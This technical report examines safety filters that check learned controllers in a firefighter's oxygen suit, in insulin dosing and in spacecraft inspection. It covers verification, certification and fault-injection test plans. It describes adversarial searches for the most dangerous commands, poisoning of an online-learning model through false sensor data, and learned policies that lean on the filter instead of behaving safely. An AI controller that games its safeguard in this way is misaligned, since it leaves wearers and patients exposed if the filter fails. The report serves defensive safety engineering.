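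For the suit, a designer could use the two bounds described earlier (a fixed allowance for sensor drift and the lowest plausible consumption) instead of relying on three standard deviations, because neither bound depends on the estimator.

### Checking the logic and the code

Engineers can check the filter's mathematics with a theorem prover, a program that verifies every step of a proof. For the suit's oxygen limit, the prover could confirm that any flow within the filter's bounds satisfies the barrier condition for all oxygen fractions, consumption rates and gas quantities in stated ranges, whereas tests can only sample those values.

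Model checking is better suited to logic that switches between modes. A model checker explores every state the logic can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. The earlier rule for raising the suit's oxygen ceiling, for example, requires a shrinking bag, falling pressure and a filter calculation with no solution. These three yes-or-no signals and the suit's five operating modes make 40 combinations, which a computer can search almost instantly. One rule to check could be that the controller can never cause the ceiling to rise.

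The tool can find the earlier loophole, in which a faulty controller imitates a leak, only if the engineers' model lets the controller affect the bag and pressure signals. Otherwise, the tool will wrongly report that the rule holds.

The code for a correct formula can still be faulty. On most computers, dividing zero by zero produces a special value called "not a number", which under the usual rules of computer arithmetic is neither larger nor smaller than any other value. If the code reads "if the command is above the maximum, send the maximum", a not-a-number command passes through unchanged. The filter should instead accept a command only if it is at least the minimum and at most the maximum, and send a replacement otherwise.

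NASA's *Software Certification in Human-Rated Missions* asks projects to show how their software handles invalid inputs like this. It also requires full modified condition/decision coverage for safety-critical components, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough for the oxygen ceiling: one with all three conditions true, and three that each make a different condition false.

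Code coverage works well for a filter, which consists mainly of explicit decisions. It is much less informative for a neural network, because a few runs can execute every line of its code while testing almost none of its behaviour. Full coverage can also miss a wrong number, so a filter that confused κ with γ could pass every coverage test.

### Solver errors and late answers

A filter that handles several commands together usually needs a numerical solver. Many solvers start with a guess and improve it until it is close enough. The result may break a limit slightly, or the solver may run out of time before it has a usable answer.

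Engineers can check the solver's answer with a short, separate piece of code instead of proving the solver correct. The code substitutes the answer into each barrier condition and rejects it if any condition fails. This code is much easier to verify than the solver, but the filter needs a safe replacement command when the code rejects an answer. For the oxygen valve, the clamp whose limits change with the state could supply this command without a solver.

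For timing, NASA wants evidence of the worst-case execution time (the longest the program could take) and, where relevant, an analysis of how processor cores interfere with each other. It also wants processor use to stay below 80 per cent under maximum load. Kingston and Johnston's estimate of under a millisecond needs this kind of support, because a solver can need many more iterations for an unusual input, and programs on other cores can delay it by using the same memory.

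It would be risky for the filter to share a processor with the planner. Suppose the filter runs every 10 milliseconds to control oxygen pulses, and each run of the planner takes 50 milliseconds. If the planner can't be interrupted, the filter misses about five cycles. At full flow, oxygen in the 10-litre loop would rise by about 0.3 percentage points in that time. If the planner froze, the filter would stop too. The filter should at least have priority over the planner, but a small separate processor would be simpler to analyse.

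### Separating the filter from what it checks

A separate processor does little good if it shares another critical part with the controller. NASA's *Software Safety Analysis* gives the example of a hazard report that lists three sensors as independent ways to detect when a spacecraft's protective cover has separated. Tracing the wiring shows that two of them share an analog-to-digital converter, which turns a sensor's voltage into a number. One electrical fault could disable both, so the project must change either the design or the report.

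The suit's three oxygen cells could have the same weakness. If a single converter reads all three, an error in its reference voltage shifts every reading by the same proportion. A 4 per cent error would make a true oxygen fraction of 23.5 per cent read as 22.6 per cent, and taking the median would not reveal it because all three readings would shift together.

NASA's *Key Considerations When Developing Avionics for Safety-Critical Systems* (2024) recommends that designers state a failure hypothesis, a description of the component failures that the system can tolerate. The hypothesis should cover data that is missing, wrong, too early, too late or out of order, as well as faults that look different to different observers. In the suit, a damaged data line might deliver the correct oxygen reading to the planner and a wrong one to the filter. NASA requires projects to mitigate any of these failures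 that could be catastrophic, or to document and strongly justify an exception.

Engineers have to look beyond the main program to check that no command bypasses the filter. Under NASA's software safety guidance, analysts search every stored command sequence, including test scripts and automatic responses to faults. In the guidance's solar-array example, no onboard sequence contains the test command that powers the deployment motors, and the project leaves that command out of the ground software's command database. The suit will probably need a workshop command that opens the oxygen valve fully, and the same precaution would make sense for that command.

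Automatic fault responses need similar attention because they can command the same hardware. In another NASA example, a spacecraft stops all oxygen injection when two of its three smoke detectors report a fire for five consecutive cycles. A false alarm is tolerable there because the crew has about an hour and a half before lack of oxygen causes injury. A firefighter working in the suit would have only about three minutes. If the suit used the same response, a false alarm could cut off the firefighter's oxygen without the filter checking the command.

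### Protecting the software and the limits

An attacker could alter the filter's software, its limits or the data it relies on. Kingston and Johnston recommend secure boot, in which the hardware checks the software's digital signature before starting it. They also recommend signing the learned models, and encrypting and authenticating the suit's internal communications. They present these measures as requirements for a future design that firefighters could use in the field.

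A signature shows that a file comes from its approved source and that nobody has changed it, but not that the file is correct. The signature should also cover the filter's settings, since changing κ or the oxygen ceiling can do as much harm as changing the code. NASA asks for digital fingerprints of each flight version and a final check of the configuration files.

The suit's metabolic model is a problem for this scheme because it keeps learning during a deployment, so its weights soon differ from the signed version. Kingston and Johnston warn that an attacker could gradually corrupt the model by feeding it false heart-rate or movement data. If the filter uses the model's consumption estimate, the attacker could raise the permitted oxygen flow without changing the filter or its limits.

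The controller should also have no means of changing the limits. Memory-protection hardware can stop the planner's program from writing to the filter's memory. Each message between them can be limited to three proposed commands, a time and a sequence number. If the filter's software has no instruction for changing a limit during a deployment, a faulty controller can't send one by mistake. Engineers would then change limits only in a workshop, by installing a new signed settings file.

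### Convincing an airworthiness authority

Rowanhill and colleagues try to fit this kind of proof into the US military's airworthiness handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C. The handbook assumes that engineers can verify a controller directly, as they can with a PID controller. They examine an abstract design in which a neural network sends commands through a filter that corrects them as little as possible.

They found that two of the criteria for software and computer systems are hard for a complex neural network to meet by the usual methods. One requires evaluating the software to eliminate hazardous events, and the other requires a plan for verifying all the system's functions.

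For both, they propose an assurance argument, a tree that breaks one main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The main claim is that the combined system stays within its limits even when the network sends an unsafe command. It rests on the claims that every command passes through the filter, that the filter sends only safe commands, and that its barrier functions are correct and can all be satisfied together. The last claim would be false for the torn suit.

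The argument needs 51 pieces of evidence, according to the text, though the categories in the accompanying table add up to 55. Mathematical proofs and analysis are the largest category, with 11. For the barrier functions alone, engineers need an approved statement of each limit, a reviewed model of the vehicle, a table of the largest expected disturbances, known delays, and tests of unusual cases. The suit's "formal guarantees" would realistically require evidence on this scale, which is far more than a formula and three simulated scenarios.

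For the first criterion, the approach covers only hazards that the filter's limits prevent. Even a perfect proof of a filter without a carbon dioxide limit would provide no evidence about carbon dioxide poisoning. Rowanhill and colleagues also left out the handbook's sections on systems and control behaviour for lack of time, and they don't present the argument for handling hardware faults. Their conclusions are not the official position of the US military, so the work shows how a project could make its case but not that an authority would accept it.

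### Standards for AI in crewed spacecraft

NASA's certification checklist for crewed missions covers the whole flight software, so adding a filter wouldn't exempt a learned controller from it. Before deployment, projects have to provide approval records for every use of AI. They also have to show that any confidence levels displayed for critical AI decisions are correct, and that the AI warns of anomalies that could lead to hazards. A barrier proof doesn't directly support any of these requirements.

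Bosch (2026) argues in a master's thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Spaceflight Safety-Critical Systems*, that no governing standard covers the safe integration of AI into such systems. SSP 50038, the space station's rules for computer control, doesn't address probabilistic behaviour, models whose reasoning engineers can't inspect, or dependence on training data. Thales Alenia Space (2025), a spacecraft manufacturer, reported that there was no universally accepted standard for validating safety-critical AI in space, and noted that Europe's space software standards were written mainly for traditional systems.

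Bosch proposes classifying AI by how deterministic and transparent it is, how much it depends on data, and how predictable its failures are. The thesis sets requirements and restrictions for each class, defines a safe operating envelope, and applies the requirements to life-support cases. Bosch checks the result against SSP 50038 and standards from other fields, including ISO 21448. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes ISO 21448 as covering systems that work as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities.

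A filter can help with some of these gaps because it can be deterministic and open to inspection even if the controller is neither, which lets engineers assess it with familiar methods. Data dependence is harder to remove if a learned model supplies any of the filter's inputs, as the metabolic model may in the suit. The operating envelope will also be wrong if the limits used to define it are wrong.

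The safety argument also depends on how people respond to the filter. In *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry*, Casey, Naik and colleagues (2025) used a structured safety argument to assess an AI system that monitors a robotic arm in human spaceflight. They considered its false alarms, its detection rate and the risk that operators would become complacent. Designers might similarly test a controller less because they expect a proven filter to catch its mistakes.

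## Testing the filter with a failing controller

A safety proof applies to a real suit only if the suit's sensors, valves and software behave as the proof assumes. Engineers can check this by fault injection, deliberately introducing failures and recording how the protection responds. For a safety filter, the most important failure to introduce is a bad controller.

### The suit's published simulations

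Kingston and Johnston compared their planner with a conventional fixed-set-point PID controller in three simulated deployments. In the first, the firefighter worked steadily at 250 watts. In the second, the firefighter alternated five minutes at 500 watts with three minutes of rest at 80 watts. In the third, the firefighter did moderate work while the surrounding temperature rose from 60 to 300 °C over 90 minutes.

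| Scenario | Tank life, PID | Tank life, planner | Gain | Peak body temperature, PID and planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady work | 142 min | 177 min | 24.6% | 38.4 and 38.2 °C |
| Bursts and rest | 98 min | 131 min | 33.7% | 38.9 and 38.5 °C |
| Rising heat | 107 min | 127 min | 18.7% | 39.5 and 39.1 °C |

None of this tests the filter. The scenarios include no controller fault, and Kingston and Johnston don't compare runs with the filter on and off or count how often it changed a command. They also claim better fire-safety margins, but their results table gives no oxygen fractions.

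The doubtful tank times also make it unclear whether the simulations enforced the fire limit. Emptying a full tank in 177 minutes requires an average flow of about 17 grams of oxygen a minute, but a firefighter consumes only about 6 at peak exertion. If the rest went into the suit, the oxygen fraction would have passed 23.5 per cent in less than half a minute, and a working filter would have cut the flow. The simulations may have used different figures from the rest of the preprint, such as a smaller starting supply. Kingston and Johnston call the results preliminary.

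### Setting up a fair test

Engineers should test each fault with three runs. In the first, they run the faulty controller with the filter on. In the second, they run the same controller with the filter off, to confirm that the fault is dangerous. If the suit stays within its limits in the second run, the first run doesn't show whether the filter works. In the third, they run a healthy controller with the filter on and count unnecessary interventions, since a filter that blocked every command could pass many fault tests.

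The starting conditions matter as much as the fault. At full flow, a suit full of ordinary air reaches the fire limit in about four seconds, but one at 23.3 per cent oxygen reaches it in about a third of a second. Each test should start from several states, including some close to the oxygen ceiling, the oxygen floor and the minimum bag volume. The simulated wearer should also switch between rest and peak exertion during the run.

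Engineers have to judge the filter by the true state of the gas, because a filter that relies on a wrong oxygen reading will record that it kept every limit even when it hasn't. In simulation, they can read the true values directly, but the simulator should include leaks, mixing delays and valve friction that the filter's own model leaves out. On hardware, they need gas analysers that the filter doesn't use.

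### Seven controller faults

In the table, "limits hold" means that the oxygen fraction stays at or below 23.5 per cent, inspired oxygen stays at or above 0.16 atmospheres, the bag stays above its minimum volume, and carbon dioxide stays below a hard limit that the suit's designers have not yet set.

| Injected fault | What to measure | Pass in simulation | Further check on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
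| Frozen output | Oxygen, bag volume, time until the system detects silence | Limits hold as the wearer moves between rest and peak exertion | Stop the planner's processor; the fallback takes over and an alarm sounds |
| Oxygen valve fully open | Highest oxygen fraction, oxygen in each pulse | Limits hold, including between control steps | Jam the valve open; a separate shut-off closes before oxygen reaches 23.5% |
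| Full scrubber bypass | Carbon dioxide in inhaled gas, damper position | Limits hold during heavy exertion | Repeat with a slow damper and partly spent soda lime |
| Rapid oscillation | Valve reversals, average oxygen flow | Limits hold, supply meets consumption, and reversals stay within the valve's rating | Run for many hours, then inspect the valve for wear |
| Late commands | Age of each command when it reaches the valve | Limits hold and no command is more than 2 seconds old | Overload the processor and delay messages on the data line |
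| Plausible but wrong commands | Time spent near each limit, time until an alarm | Limits hold and an alarm sounds before inspired oxygen falls below 0.19 atmospheres | Repeat with drifting oxygen cells |
| Commands found by an adversary | Smallest margin to any limit | Limits hold for the whole search, and the search finds planted bugs | Replay the most dangerous sequences |

The 2-second figure is an example. Designers would have to derive the right value from how fast the gas can change, and it would be shorter for a 10-litre breathing loop.

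A frozen controller keeps sending its last command. Without a filter, that command can become dangerous less than 90 seconds after the wearer's exertion changes. Engineers should test two versions of this fault. In one, messages stop arriving, which a watchdog timer can detect. In the other, new messages keep arriving with the same numbers, so the watchdog detects nothing and only the limits protect the wearer.

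The fully open valve needs separate software and hardware tests, because a jammed valve does not respond to the filter and only the shut-off valve can stop the flow. If the suit contains 22.8 per cent oxygen when the valve jams, the shut-off valve has just over one second to act.

The filter in the preprint would fail the full-bypass test because it has no hard limit on carbon dioxide. Suppose the designers add a limit of 1.5 per cent. Without a filter, carbon dioxide would reach that level in about 53 seconds of heavy exertion. Engineers should repeat the test with the fans running slowly, and again with the scrubber above 80 °C, when a healthy controller might correctly open the bypass.

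Rapid oscillation can defeat a filter that only checks the size of each command. If the controller alternates every second between no oxygen and 6.4 grams a minute, each command may be acceptable in the suit's current state, but the valve still wears out. Kingston and Johnston penalise their learned policy for reversing the valve more than twice a second. But if the policy issues one command a second, like the planner, it can never reverse the valve that often, and it could still wear the valve out with slower reversals without receiving the full penalty.

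Limiting how fast the valve opens can create a new problem. Suppose the flow can rise by only 0.5 grams a minute each second but can fall instantly. The same alternating commands then deliver an average of 0.25 grams a minute, about a tenth of what a firefighter uses at moderate exertion. Within about three minutes, the filter's lower limits would have to take over. This fault appears only when engineers test the rate limit and the filter together.

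Tests of late commands should include delays shorter and longer than the planner's 100-millisecond deadline. A planner that misses every second deadline may be harder to handle than one that stops completely, because the suit would alternate between the planner's commands and the learned policy's. If those commands differ, the valve could oscillate even though neither controller is oscillating.

Plausible but wrong commands are the hardest to detect. A controller that supplies 90 per cent of the oxygen the wearer needs at moderate exertion breaks no limit at first. Inspired oxygen falls below 0.19 atmospheres after about nine minutes, and a bag with 3.5 litres to spare reaches its minimum after about 19. The filter would then stop the bag from emptying, but the wearer would already have spent about ten minutes with less oxygen than the designers intended. To pass the test, the system must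 therefore raise an early alarm as well as enforce its limits.

### Searching for the worst commands

Engineers can't test every sequence of commands. Even with only ten settings for each of the suit's three commands, there are 1,000 combinations per second and 10<sup>60</sup> possible sequences over 20 seconds. An adversarial search can look for the dangerous ones, using a genetic algorithm or a reinforcement-learning agent that is rewarded for bringing the suit closer to a limit. The search should control the timing of messages as well as the commands, and it should try to make the suit wrongly raise its oxygen ceiling.

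Kingston and Johnston recommend testing the learned policy offline by having an adversary manipulate its observations or rewards. Those tests would show whether someone can make the policy misbehave. A test of the filter must assume that the policy already misbehaves and let the adversary set the candidate command directly.

A search may find nothing because it is a poor search. Engineers can check it by planting known errors in a copy of the filter, such as the wrong amount of gas for a small breathing loop. If the search misses those errors, its failure to find others is weak evidence that none exist. Any dangerous sequence it finds should become a test that every later version of the software must pass.

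### Moving from simulation to hardware

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of test for spacecraft software. The first simulates everything. The second runs the software on the real processor but still simulates the sensors and actuators. The third adds physical hardware. For the suit, the second test would check timing, and the third would check the valve, damper, fans and oxygen cells. A breathing machine that consumes oxygen and produces carbon dioxide should replace the wearer, in a rig with no ignition sources.

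Hobbs and colleagues report that most of their filter configurations took well under 2 milliseconds on the processors they tested. The filter ran faster when the controller's commands were already safe, so a timing test with a working controller would underestimate how long the filter takes in an emergency. Engineers should measure the filter's speed during the fault tests, especially when the system is near several limits at once.

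### A filter for insulin advice

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests a filter on learned controllers that had to treat unfamiliar simulated patients. The controllers advise people with diabetes when to take a dose of insulin and when to eat. The filter checks this advice but can't stop any background insulin from a pump, because the simulations keep it at a fixed rate. The patients follow the advice unless one of the simulator's own safety rules blocks it.

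The study covered 72 combinations of eight learning algorithms, three age groups, and three kinds of treatment: type 1 diabetes with a pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. Each controller learned from one patient in simulated one-day episodes, then treated nine others for seven days. The main measure was time in range, the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

All eight algorithms train controllers to respect safety constraints. Seven produced controllers that kept their training patients in range 83 to 89 per cent of the time. With unfamiliar patients and no filter, this fell to between 74 and 78 per cent. The eighth, PCPO, produced a controller that kept even its training patients in range only 37 per cent of the time.

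The filter, which Kwon and colleagues call a shield, uses a learned model to predict glucose over the next two hours. It checks the controller's most likely insulin doses, each combined with every available meal size. Its response depends on the current glucose level:

- Below 60 mg/dL, it recommends rescue carbohydrates and blocks insulin, without using the prediction.
- From 60 to 80 mg/dL, it pauses the predictive check and relies on the controller.
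- At 80 mg/dL or above, it penalises options that the model predicts will take glucose too low or too high.

The pause keeps the shield from overreacting to noise near the lower limit, where a small amount can change a prediction from safe to unsafe and trigger repeated carbohydrate recommendations. But the pause also leaves the controller unchecked when glucose is already low, which is a problem if the controller is faulty. The simulator partly compensates by rejecting any insulin dose when the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL.

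### Why the shield only lowers the odds

The controller assigns a probability to each possible recommendation. The shield changes these probabilities according to

$$\pi_{\text{shielded}}(a) \propto \pi(a)\,e^{M(a)}$$

where π(a) is the controller's probability for action a. M(a) is zero for an action the shield accepts and −5, −10 or −15 for one it considers risky. Kwon and colleagues choose the size of the penalty separately for each algorithm.

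Suppose the controller gives a risky dose a 90 per cent probability and a safe one 10 per cent. A penalty of −5 lowers the risky dose's probability to about 6 per cent, and a penalty of −10 lowers it to about 0.04 per cent. Kwon and colleagues chose finite penalties so that every option keeps some probability. This is reasonable when the predictions may be wrong, because a shield that banned every option would leave the patient with no recommendation.

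An oxygen valve needs a stricter rule. If a controller issues one command a second, a command with a 6 per cent probability would occur several times a minute. The shield also checks only the most likely doses, so if it penalises all of them, it may shift the probability towards doses it hasn't checked.

### Results with strong and weak controllers

The next table shows how much the shield changed time in range, in percentage points. PPO-Lag and CPO were two of the stronger algorithms.

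| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| Average of all eight | +4.5 | +7.8 | +4.4 |

In their summary, Kwon and colleagues report gains of 13 to 14 per cent for strong baselines, but those figures apply only to type 2 diabetes with a pump. A gain of 14 percentage points adds about 3.4 hours a day with glucose in range. For type 1, they report an average gain of 6.08 points, which roughly matches their table only without PCPO and CUP, the two algorithms the shield didn't help. In type 2 without a pump, the shield made glucose more variable for three of the eight algorithms.

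PCPO is the closest to a failing controller in the study, and the shield barely helped it. The shield can only choose among the controller's likely recommendations, so it can't help much when most of them are bad. The suit's filter doesn't have this limitation, because it can calculate a permitted oxygen flow however bad the candidate command is.

Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield with simple fixed rules. It forces the patient to eat when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, forces a correction dose when glucose is above 250 and little recent insulin is still active, and blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling. With most algorithms, this shield did worse than the predictive one, and often worse than no shield. Insulin keeps working for hours, so a forced dose could push glucose too low, a forced meal could then push it too high, and the cycle would repeat. With the weakest controllers,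 the simple rules sometimes did better than the predictive shield because they could override the controller completely.

The predictive shield depends on an accurate model. Its safety theorem assumes that the model rarely overestimates glucose by more than a set margin. Kwon and colleagues set the shield's lower threshold at 80 mg/dL, which leaves a margin of 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit, roughly twice the model's typical error of 4.4. In a separate test on unfamiliar patients, however, the average error was 13 mg/dL for adults with type 1 diabetes and 30 for children. The margin looks too small for these patients, even though the shield improved the results of most type 1 controllers.

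The study was run entirely in simulation. It varied the patients but did not introduce faults into the controllers, so it covers none of the seven faults in the suit's test plan. Kwon and colleagues also note that unannounced meals or sudden stress could make the predictions wrong.

### Spacecraft filters with real measurements

Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) tested a filter against a deliberately bad controller in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*. Small drones in a laboratory flew scaled-down versions of the path one spacecraft takes to inspect another. The bad controller steered the inspecting craft straight at its target. The filter had to keep the centres of the two craft at least 10 metres apart, the distance at which the craft would touch.

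When the filter used simulated positions, the simulated craft stayed outside the limit, but the drone following it sometimes crossed the limit because the filter did not receive the drone's real position. When Dunlap and colleagues fed the drone's measured position back to the filter, both the drone and the simulated craft crossed the limit, then settled close to it instead of continuing towards the target.

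The filter greatly reduced the error but didn't keep the limit, so it failed by the standard proposed for the suit. Dunlap and colleagues suggest barrier functions that allow for disturbances. The result also supports testing with real measurements before trusting a filter that has only passed in simulation.

The laboratory had a second filter to keep drones from hitting the walls, and in some runs it changed the drone's path. A test rig for the suit would need similar emergency protection, and engineers would have to record each time it acted. Otherwise they might credit the suit's filter with preventing an accident when the rig's protection had done so.

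Dunlap and colleagues also added the spacecraft filter to a neural network trained without it. In a run with simulated positions, the filter kept the network within its limits, often intervening to enforce those on speed. The craft flew a slightly tighter orbit and missed some inspection points, but used less fuel.

### Controllers that depend on the filter

A controller trained with the filter switched on can come to depend on it. Hobbs and colleagues summarise an earlier study from their programme, which found that such controllers enter risky states and let the filter take over instead of learning to behave safely. Adding a penalty for each intervention to the reward can discourage this.

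The suit's learned policy may have the same weakness. Kingston and Johnston don't state whether the filter is active during training, and their reward function has no penalty for interventions. Engineers could test for dependence by switching the filter off in simulation and counting how often the policy crosses a limit. If a policy depends on the filter, a single filter fault can endanger the wearer even when the policy is working as trained.

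In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) trained controllers with and without a filter that enforces nine limits together. When the limits conflict, the filter can relax some of them for a penalty. They recommend a penalty weight of zero for limits that the filter must never relax, but in their formula as written, a weight of zero removes the penalty for relaxing a limit. They presumably intend the software to rule out relaxation for those limits, but a programmer who copied the formula directly could disable the most important protections. A fault test that forced several limits to conflict should reveal the mistake.

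### The number of tests needed

Passing a test many times limits how likely a failure can be, but the limit falls slowly. If each independent trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of N passes in a row is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on p:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The approximation works well when N is large. The 2,000 simulated starts without a failure in the earlier spacecraft study give an upper bound of about 0.15 per cent for starting positions chosen in the same way. The 14 successful scenarios with the modified F-16 give an upper bound of about 19 per cent. Even if the suit's three scenarios had tested the filter, three passes would only show that its failure probability was below about 63 per cent.

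The same rule applies to operating time. To support a claim of at most one failure per million hours at 95 per cent confidence, engineers need about three million hours without a failure. One suit would have to run continuously for 342 years to reach that total, and a fleet of 1,000 suits, each used for an hour a week, would take about 58 years. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Strictly, the count starts again whenever engineers change the software in a way that could affect safety.

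Simulation is much faster. A hundred processors, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, could simulate three million hours in 30 hours. But the result would apply to the simulator, and the count would leave out any hazard that its model doesn't include.

Fault injection reduces testing time by causing controller errors deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 hours, and the filter fails to contain one such error in 1,000. Harm would then occur about once every million hours. About 3,000 injected faults without a failure would support the filter's assumed failure rate. At ten minutes each, they would take 500 hours on a test rig. Engineers would still need separate evidence for the controller's error rate.

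The 3,000 trials need to vary as real deployments do, and their mix of faults should resemble the mix in use. Repeating the same fault from the same starting state wouldn't be enough. Results from an adversarial search don't belong in this calculation because the search selects for unusual cases.

The mix of injected faults also has to include common-cause failures. Suppose one controller error in 100 comes from a fault that also disables the filter, such as a bad oxygen reading that both use. Harm would then occur at least once every 100,000 hours, ten times the target rate. If the injected faults affected only the controller's commands, the filter could pass all 3,000 trials despite this weakness.
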